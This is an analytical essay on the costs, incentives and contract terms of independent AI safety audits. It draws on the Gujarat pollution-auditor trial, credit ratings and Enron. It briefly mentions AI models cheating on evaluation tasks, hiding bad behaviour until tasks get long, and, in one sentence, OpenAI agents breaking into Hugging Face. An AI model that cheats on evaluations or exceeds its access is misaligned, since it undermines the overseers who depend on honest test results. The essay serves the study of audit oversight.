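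Running the model can cost almost nothing or take up most of an evaluation's budget. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that by the middle of 2026 a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for $0.0004 per question, or 40 cents per thousand questions. Agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, can cost far more. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents in a test METR published in July 2026 could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs while trying to speed up the training of a language model. METR's standard measurement of a new model takes about 1,000 runs, six on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At $10,000 each, 1,000 runs would cost $10 million, though most of the tasks in the standard measurement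 are much smaller.

Auditors also use AI for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Six auditors working for 80 days would cost about $576,000 in labour at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human work in its July study. AI use would add another $1.15 million at OpenAI's median, or $11 million at the 90th percentile. Auditors probably need less AI than people who build models with it, so these sums are only a guide to scale. The cost may not appear in an evaluator's accounts, because developers often supply METR and others with free tokens.

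Staff time is harder to reduce. METR's 1,000 runs should in theory finish in about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to connect the model, find the software tools it works best with, and restart runs when something breaks. They also check for cheating. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review them. A model that often cheats therefore costs more to test. AI has not replaced senior staff. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its employees considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

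To time people on its tasks, METR hires software engineers and other specialists with an average of about five years' experience. It averages the times of those who succeed, so an evaluator that pays by the hour also pays for failed attempts that give it no completion time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR as saying that its tasks rarely penalize a single mistake, partly to keep the cost of these human runs down. In many real jobs a single mistake can ruin the work, so the budget affects what the test can show.

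Some answers also need expert graders. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why expert work becomes more expensive as models improve. In their model, the power of a test item to tell the best AI systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so an item is most useful when its difficulty matches what the best models can do. As c rises, evaluators must keep replacing items with harder ones, which fewer people can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item climbs ever more steeply with its difficulty. That seems plausible, but the model doesn't tell us how steeply.

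Public prices for secure facilities are hard to find, but much of the cost is fixed. A secure room and its staff cost about the same whether the evaluator does one audit a year or five, so an evaluator with one or two clients has to recover the whole fixed cost from them.

The amount of repeat testing depends on how often developers release models. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR posted results for eight models and still listed three recent models it had not measured. New tests can also require retesting old models. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A developer that wants to compare this year's audit with last year's may have to pay for tests of both models.

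### Harder tests and cheaper models

Human comparison runs are the clearest example of how cost can grow with capability. Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks and hires three people for each task, paying them $100 an hour each. For one-hour tasks, this costs 50 × 3 × 1 × $100 = $15,000. The table shows how this illustrative cost changes as the tasks get longer.

| Hours per task | Cost of comparison runs | Time one person needs for one task |
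|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | An hour |
| 8 | $120,000 | A working day |
| 27 | $405,000 | About three and a half working days |
| 270 | $4,050,000 | Nearly seven working weeks |

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, so tasks of that length are already relevant. It also reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continues for another year, the comparison runs alone will cost slightly more than the whole $4 million illustrative audit.

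An evaluator could easily have budgeted too little. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. An evaluator that used that figure to budget a two-year contract would have expected the cost of comparison runs to rise about elevenfold, but at the newer pace it would rise a hundredfold.

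An evaluator that keeps using shorter tasks gets imprecise results. METR's older set had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's uncertainty range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours because too few tasks were hard enough. For some tasks, METR asks experts to estimate how long the work would take instead of paying people to do it, which is much cheaper but less reliable. Many parts of an audit, such as checking a company's security or looking for signs of deception, don't require human completion times, so the cost of a whole audit need not rise tenfold a year.

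Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is consistent with METR's finding, because Roodman and Bye keep the test the same and look for the cheapest model that can pass it, while METR needs harder tests for each generation of models. Last year's test is now very cheap to run, but it may be so easy for the newest models that the result means little.

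Suppose human comparison runs and model use each cost $405,000 this year, and next year's tasks are ten times as long. The comparison runs will cost $4.05 million. If model use also grows tenfold but its price falls 13-fold, it will cost about $312,000. The total will rise from $810,000 to about $4.36 million because contractors' wages have not fallen along with the price of AI.

This sum probably understates the cost of using models, because auditors usually test the newest model, often at its most expensive setting. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after models first reach it, by 66% a quarter, so auditors who test a model before release pay the most for its performance. The savings also vary by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another.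 However, AI has so far managed longer tasks without extravagant spending. Redwood Research found that time horizons still doubled about every three months when it counted only runs under strict cost limits.

### Five ways to exceed the budget

Some evaluators may underbid deliberately. With only six possible clients, an evaluator might accept a loss on its first audit in the hope of a long relationship, or to get access to a model it couldn't otherwise study. It then has to recover the loss through later contracts, extra charges or less thorough work.

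Honest bidders can also bid too low. Suppose an audit would cost any of three evaluators $4.0 million, and each makes an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $3.0 million and $5.0 million. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the three averages only $3.5 million. If each evaluator bids its estimate plus the same fee, the one with the lowest estimate wins, and that estimate is usually below the true cost, a problem economists call the winner's curse. With n bidders, the lowest estimate in this example averages $3.0 million + $2.0 million ÷ (n + 1), so a sensible bidder adds more to its estimate when it has more rivals. AI audits attract few bidders, which limits the problem, but cost estimates probably vary widely in such a new field, which makes it worse.

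Only the developer can prevent late delivery of the model, but under a fixed-price contract the evaluator bears the cost unless the contract includes a charge for delay. Six people who wait two weeks for access cost $72,000 at $150 an hour, unless they have other work to do. If the release date stays the same, the evaluator also has to pay for overtime or drop some tests.

Findings add work that nobody could have budgeted for. A strange result in one test may lead the auditor to read thousands of logs, repeat the test on earlier versions of the model and interview the people who trained it. In the illustrative audit, this work adds $5 million to an ordinary cost of $3 million. It seems wrong to call the overrun a budgeting failure, because people commission audits in case there is something to find.

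New model versions can add a lot to the cost of an evaluation if the contract doesn't say how many it covers. If the core audit costs $3 million and each retest costs a quarter of that, four new versions in a year would double the bill. Developers also sometimes change a model during an evaluation, and the evaluator must then decide whether the earlier results still apply.

The fairest rule is probably for each side to pay for what it controls. The evaluator should pay for overruns caused by its own bad estimates, and the developer should pay for those caused by late access or additional model versions. Neither side is at fault when a finding needs more work, so the contract should set aside separate money for that.

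### Tankers, spacecraft and telescopes

Governments have much more experience with cost overruns than AI developers do. RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008) traced the causes of cost growth in 35 major US defence programmes. Decisions, mostly by the government, accounted for more than two-thirds of it. Changes in the number of weapons added 22% to the original estimates, new requirements 13% and schedule changes 9%, while errors in estimating cost added 10%. The nearest equivalents of these decisions in an audit are extra model versions, a wider scope and a delayed release, and the developer largely controls all three.

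Who pays for overruns depends heavily on the contract, as some of the best-known US programmes show.

| Programme | Main contract type | Price or estimate at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC-46 tanker aircraft | Fixed-price incentive | $4.9 billion ceiling for development (2011) | Boeing lost more than $7 billion on the programme, including production |
| NASA commercial crew, Boeing | Fixed price | Up to $4.2 billion (2014) | Boeing lost more than $2 billion |
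| NASA commercial crew, SpaceX | Fixed price | Up to $2.6 billion (2014) | SpaceX has carried astronauts since 2020 |
| James Webb Space Telescope | Cost-plus | About $5 billion (2009) | NASA's cost rose to $9.7 billion |
| Boosters and engines for NASA's Space Launch System | Cost-plus | About $7 billion | NASA's projected cost rose to at least $13.1 billion |

Boeing appears to have deliberately underbid for the KC-46 tanker. Within months of winning the contract, it expected development to cost about $300 million more than the ceiling. It may have accepted that loss because the Air Force planned to buy 179 aircraft and other countries might buy more. The ceiling protected the Air Force's budget, but the first tanker arrived late, in January 2019, and the cameras for guiding the refuelling boom had serious faults.

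Even a fixed price may rise if the buyer cannot wait. NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing about $287 million above the fixed prices for some later crew flights, partly because it feared a gap in access to the space station. Boeing disputed the findings. Its capsule did not carry astronauts until June 2024, and it returned without them that September because of thruster problems and helium leaks.

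NASA had the opposite experience with the Webb telescope. Cost-plus contracts made it pay for years of delay, but they also let engineers keep fixing and testing a telescope that nobody could repair after launch, and it has worked extremely well. An independent panel in 2010 blamed much of the early overrun on poor management and a budget with too little in reserve, so a different contract would not have prevented all of it.

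These famous cases cannot show which contract type is cheaper overall, because agencies tend to use cost-plus for their most uncertain projects, which would probably overrun more under any contract. The choice of supplier matters too, since SpaceX did well under the same type of contract that cost Boeing billions.

The lesson that fixed prices protect the buyer is especially hard to apply to audits. Boeing couldn't deliver a tanker without refuelling equipment, so it had to keep spending when costs rose. An auditor whose costs rise can do less work and still deliver a report on time, and its accounts would show no overrun.

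### Remedies and their side effects

Pricing an audit in stages avoids having to guess the whole cost at the start. The parties agree a price for a first round of tests and use what they learn to price the next. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation and security recommends a similar approach for evaluators with limited resources, who should decide which results would change a decision, begin with light tests, and go deeper if they see a signal. The main drawback is that every new stage gives the developer a chance to stop. Light tests may also miss problems in a model that behaves well until a task becomes long or difficult, so a clean first stage should not automatically end the audit.

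A capped contingency is a reserve for ordinary problems such as broken software or late access. On the $3 million core audit, a 10% contingency would be $300,000, enough for the two-week delay described earlier and some repeated tests. The evaluator may treat the reserve as part of its normal budget and spend all of it, so the contract should require the evaluator to justify each withdrawal and return what is left to the developer.

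A reserve of this kind cannot cover a major finding. In the illustrative audit, the $5 million investigation has an expected cost of $1 million. A developer that set aside only that amount would not need it 80% of the time and would be $4 million short the other 20%. A separate budget for unexpected findings should therefore cover what a serious investigation might cost, even though the money will usually go unspent. Six developers would have to set aside a total of $30 million, although they would spend an average of only $6 million a year. Holding that much money would be expensive for the evaluators, but not for the developers.

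The contract also has to define a finding. A loose definition can let the evaluator charge ordinary overruns to this budget, but one that is too strict may require proof before the evaluator has had the money to look for it. A reasonable test might be "evidence that, if confirmed, would change a safety claim." Withdrawals, like time sheets, can reveal a finding before the evaluator is ready to report it, so whoever holds the money should keep the details confidential until then.

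If the developer reimburses computing costs without a markup, the evaluator no longer has to budget for one of the hardest items to forecast. As with other reimbursed costs, the evaluator then has little reason to avoid waste, and one heavy user can spend $23,000 a day. A monthly limit that the evaluator can exceed by giving a written reason would help. For the developer's own models, list prices overstate the real cost. It is simpler for the developer to supply those tokens directly, although free use can make the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

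These remedies all fail if the examined company can end the search by refusing to pay more. The developer should therefore commit the investigation money before the audit starts and let someone else decide when to release it. An outside account could hold the $5 million, and a referee chosen in advance could approve withdrawals within a few days. The committee of independent directors that the White House accord requires might serve as the referee, but an outsider would be better because the committee is still part of the company.

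An auditor with guaranteed funding may investigate for too long, and the referee may know too little to object, so the budget still needs a limit. If the auditor reaches that limit with questions unanswered, it should list them in its report and explain that the money ran out. Readers would then know that the audit had stopped early, and the developer would have a reason to pay for the remaining work.

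## What happens to findings when the examined company pays

An auditor with enough money and time may still go easy on the company that pays its fee. Under the auditee-pays model, the examined company chooses and pays its examiner. Most audits of company accounts and most credit ratings follow this model, as does Accenture's work at Anthropic. The arrangement can affect what a report says even when nobody takes a bribe.

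### How payment can reach a finding

The company can choose an examiner it expects to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators who want repeat business then have a reason to be lenient. It compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another.

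Developers can bias results by shopping around for an auditor, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three honest auditors independently assess a borderline model, and each has a 50% chance of judging it safe. If the developer could see all three opinions and publish only one, it would have a favourable one to publish 87.5% of the time. Developers don't usually get three complete audits before choosing, but they can read auditors' past reports and hire the one that seems most likely to give a favourable opinion.

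An evaluation with a narrow scope can mislead readers even if every sentence in its report is true. When OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, it said in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed a month earlier, according to Mother Jones. Another of the four, Transluce, can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR is unpaid, so payment can't explain its narrower scope, and changing who pays would not stop a developer from limiting access.

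The company may also influence the wording. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The companies have trade secrets to protect, but arguing about what is confidential also gives them a chance to ask for gentler wording. An evaluator may also soften a sentence before the company sees the draft, without any outsider knowing.

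Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on its results, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that even unpaid researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

Unconscious bias is the hardest of these to detect. An auditor who has spent four months with a developer's staff may come to like them and find their explanations convincing. The auditor might then rerun a test that came out badly, in case something went wrong, but accept one that came out well. Each decision would look reasonable, but together they would favour the developer.

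### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most direct evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's state pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But among plants that reported a price, the average audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the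 trial, would cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

The trial covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random assignment, 233 came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
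- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks", in which they returned to the plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

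Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups. Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of readings exceeded the limit for suspended particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also tended to report figures just below the limit, which may have attracted less attention than implausibly clean ones.

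| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average gap between reported and measured pollution by nearly 70%.

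Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. At plants under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the new rules probably did not simply attract more honest firms. The evidence is weaker when this comparison also takes account of the back-checks, because there were far fewer of them. The improvement is then smaller and not statistically significant.

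About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. (For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so 0.21 would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. It shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

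The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants probably responded because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences. The White House accord sets no penalty for a developer that receives a bad report, so accurate AI audits might change developers' behaviour less than the Gujarat results suggest.

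### What the trial can and cannot separate

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so we can't tell from the trial which part mattered most. The trial didn't test what happens when a central pool pays the auditors but companies still choose them, or when companies pay but someone else chooses. Duflo and colleagues would have needed many more plants to test each part separately.

The researchers argue that random assignment, higher pay and back-checks depend on each other. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the work, and back-checks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if a reputation for leniency still wins contracts. Without any checking, auditors might keep the higher pay or pass it back to the plant.

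The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under those rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at the start of the second year. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check there. Extra income alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since a firm that worked under both sets of rules had that income at every plant, yet reported differently under each set.

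An outsider could check part of an AI audit by rerunning a standard test on the same version of a model, much as the colleges returned to the same chimney. But no instrument can re-measure an auditor's judgement that a developer's safety practices are good enough, and a second expert who checks that judgement may only add another opinion.

### Ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit ratings are closer to AI audits because they depend on judgement and often on confidential information. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until July 1974, the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold its bond ratings to investors. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier.

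*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging issuers, after which S&P's ratings rose to match them. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. The higher ratings saved issuers about $51,000 a year in 1974.

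A higher rating is not necessarily a less accurate one, however. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same changes and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those paid by investors. Bonsall suggests that a contract with the borrower should help private information reach the agency. If so, some of the earlier ratings may have been too low because the agency knew too little.

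A serious argument for letting AI developers pay is that an evaluator under contract may see training data and internal records that an outsider never would. A slightly biased report based on those records could be more useful than an unbiased one based on a public chatbot. But developers can give an evaluator internal access without paying it, as METR's work at Anthropic shows.

More recent evidence points more clearly to bias. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examines loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. A downgrade costs some of these borrowers much more than others, and the paper finds that agencies were reluctant to impose the expensive ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade reduced its likelihood in a given quarter by about 26% relative to the average, and the effect was stronger for the agencies'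 most profitable clients.

Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loans over time, so borrowers' initial choice of a lenient agency is unlikely to explain the result. Hidden bad news is also unlikely to explain it, since the pattern held during publicly visible collapses in commodity prices. The banks that made the loans charged more interest where the conflict was greater, so they seem to have known about the problem. Investors who bought the loans later were less well protected. In AI, customers who read a published audit report probably resemble the later investors more than they resemble the banks.

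Comparisons between credit rating agencies give mixed results. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither payment model made ratings stricter or more accurate overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The quality of the agency may matter as much as who pays it. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflates them but doubts that removing this incentive to inflate ratings would be enough to make them accurate.

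More competition does not reliably solve this problem. Herpfer and Maturana cite an earlier study in which the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings fell as competition from Fitch increased. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of AI auditors, which would bring in more expertise. But if developers still choose their auditors, a larger pool will also give them more chances to find a lenient one.

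### Enron and the accounts

The best-known failure in company auditing is Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen's audit business the next year. The case shows that a large, famous firm can fail badly, but one scandal isn't enough to estimate how often payment changes an audit.

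Wider studies have had mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies which paid their auditors more for non-audit work showed more signs of manipulating their reported earnings. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between non-audit fees and whether auditors warned that a struggling client might not survive. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the gain from pleasing a client. Clients paid the auditors in both studies, so neither can show what would have happened if somebody else had paid.

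The Enron case is relevant to Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because Accenture could lose much more than an audit fee if the relationship went wrong, though there is no evidence that the partnership has affected its findings.

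### Can reputation, liability or expertise keep an auditor honest?

The usual defence of the auditee-pays model is that an auditor sells credibility, so no client will want its reports if people stop believing them. Brundage and colleagues are worried about the model, but they also say that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments.

How well reputation keeps an auditor honest depends on how many clients it has and how likely it is to be found out. Suppose an auditor works for all six developers in the illustrative market and makes a profit of $0.4 million a year from each. An honest report would lose it one client, while a lenient one would keep that client but lose it all six if exposed. Leniency protects $0.4 million a year and risks $2.4 million, so honesty is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above about 17%. With two clients,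 the chance would have to be above 50%. With only one, the auditor has no other clients to lose, so its reputation gives it no financial reason to be honest.

The chance of exposure is probably low in AI. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so anyone can compare a credit rating with what happened. But if an evaluator reports that a model shows no dangerous behaviour, the report may be wrong for years without any visible harm. Even a serious incident may not show that the evaluator was careless. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. An evaluator could therefore blame the limits of the science, often fairly. Some failures do become public, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and more may as companies give agents more to do.

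The small number of well-known evaluators probably helps. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in concentrated audit markets, and in related work they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But they also warn that recent US history suggests very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without a regulator. A developer has much more reason to choose a respected evaluator if it needs to convince an insurer or a government than if it only needs to keep a promise to hire an auditor.

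The record on liability is discouraging. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that this reduced rating bias in the loans they studied, and the agencies' behaviour was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The settlements concerned a different product, so a law aimed directly at careless audits might do better. But an AI evaluator with a few dozen staff couldn't pay large damages, and a court would find it hard to define negligence without an agreed standard for the work.

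Expertise helps auditors find problems but doesn't ensure that they report them. Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and they still reported false readings. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The results of the Gujarat trial give more reason for hope, since many of the same experts reported more truthfully when the rules changed.

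Unlike these auditors, many AI evaluators work for nonprofits and chose the job because they worry about AI, so they may well accept a financial loss to publish an unfavorable finding. This protects against deliberate leniency, but less so against unconscious bias. An evaluator that cares deeply about safety may also be especially reluctant to lose access to the models it wants to study.

### The missing measurements in AI

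No published study appears to measure whether payment by a developer changes an AI evaluator's findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the funders but does not report testing whether their money affects results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers research papers rather than evaluations, and it studies who cites them, not whether their findings favour the companies that paid.

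There are too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's to be practical. Six developers that each bought one audit a year would take almost 80 years to produce 473 audits. A developer could run a smaller experiment now by giving the same version of a model to two evaluators, one that it pays and one with other funding. Both would run the same tests and submit their conclusions before seeing each other's. The experiment would need repeating with several pairs of evaluators, because any two experts may disagree for reasons unrelated to money. It would also miss any bias in the choice of evaluator or the scope of the work.

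In the payment appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that audits will turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. They list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, by regulators or through an industry levy. But they find little evidence on how well these work, so they recommend more research rather than a particular payment model. In the main text, they ask for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the companies that signed the White House accord are still choosing their own auditors.

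The case for taking the choice of auditor away from the examined company already looks fairly strong, though this caution about alternatives is reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the outcome. The Gujarat results support the idea, but the researchers filled the central pool with money raised for the study. The trial therefore did not test whether the plants would try to influence a pool they paid for themselves.

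## Terms that protect an auditor's independence

As long as developers choose their own auditors, an auditor's independence depends largely on its contract and the few rules that limit the contract's terms. The most detailed rules come from Illinois, whose governor signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already placed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

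### Appointment, scope and dismissal

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers choose their own auditors. A company must hire an auditor every year if it trains models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets these conditions if that is later. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A consultancy with little background in AI could probably pass this test if it had hired a few specialists.

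Developers also find their own evaluators under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that signatories can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent outsiders must assess a model for systemic (very large-scale) risks, unless the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe or cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because evaluators are scarce, the second exception could matter a lot. A developer that offers four days and demands a veto over publication may find no good evaluator willing to take the job, and it is unclear whether that would count as a reasonable effort. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) leaves its members more freedom, since its report describes how they use outside assessments "where appropriate".

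The White House accord does not define who may carry out the assessments. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from the stricter qualifications the article recommends. The criticism still seems right, and an analysis in the National Law Review makes much the same point about independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies will help decide what counts as an adequate check on themselves.

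The committee of independent directors that the accord requires would be a better choice than management to appoint the auditor. Such committees have appointed and overseen the financial auditors of US public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. Independent directors still have a duty to the company, but they are less likely than a product team to have staked their reputations on a release date.

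Illinois sets a minimum scope for the audit. The auditor must check whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, reported on its new models, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Since the developer writes the framework, a company may pass more easily by promising less. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which gives a determined auditor some room to look further. A good contract would let the auditor criticise the framework itself and add questions during the work without management's permission.

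Neither the Illinois act nor the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published restrict a developer's power to dismiss its auditor. A developer could therefore end an audit as soon as the auditor asks for worrying logs. US public companies must announce within four business days that their auditor has left, and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's version. AI developers could adopt the same rule. A three-year appointment would also help if only the independent directors could end it early.

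### Money, shares and jobs

Illinois lets developers pay their auditors, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. OpenAI makes a similar promise in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, free or subsidised model use, or both, and some decline it.

A developer can obey this rule and still use payment to pressure the auditor, because neither document controls when payment is due. Suppose the illustrative audit has a fixed price of $4.4 million, and the developer holds back a quarter of it until it accepts the final report. While they argue about its wording, the auditor has $1.1 million at stake, almost three times its expected profit of $0.4 million. Payments should be due on fixed dates or when the auditor delivers a signed report that covers every agreed question, whether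 or not the developer likes the answers.

The Illinois act also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", but it doesn't define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, and an ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't, since the act's next sentence allows it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a large consulting contract, a joint business or a million dollars' worth of free model use. The act is less strict about individuals. An auditor who used to work for the developer might still own its shares, and the act requires the audit report to disclose such conflicts among staff but doesn't expressly prohibit them. A careful contract would ban everyone on the audit team from owning shares in the developer or in its rivals, whose shares might gain value after a bad report.

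Other business with the same client is a bigger problem for consultancies than for small nonprofits. US rules bar accounting firms from bookkeeping and certain other work for public companies they audit, because the firms would then be checking their own work. Desai gives a similar example from AI, in which a firm helps design a developer's safety controls and then reviews them. A contract should at least ban the auditor from such design work. The broader ban in the evaluators' open letter, which covers all other significant business, would be easier to apply because nobody would have to decide which services come too close to the audit.

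An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year may not want to embarrass it now, and developers can usually pay more than nonprofits. The Illinois act has no rule on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. In the US, an accounting firm cannot audit a public company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A similar one-year gap would be harder on AI evaluators than on accountants, because few people have the skills and many of the jobs are at the developers. At a minimum, an auditor who starts job talks with the client should report them immediately and leave the audit.

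Illinois also lets the same auditor return every year, indefinitely. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports under the old rules, so rotation alone is not enough, but it can keep friendships and habits from building up. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change after five years but lets the firm stay. That would suit AI better than changing the whole firm, because only a few organisations can do the work and a new one might need months to learn how a developer's systems work.

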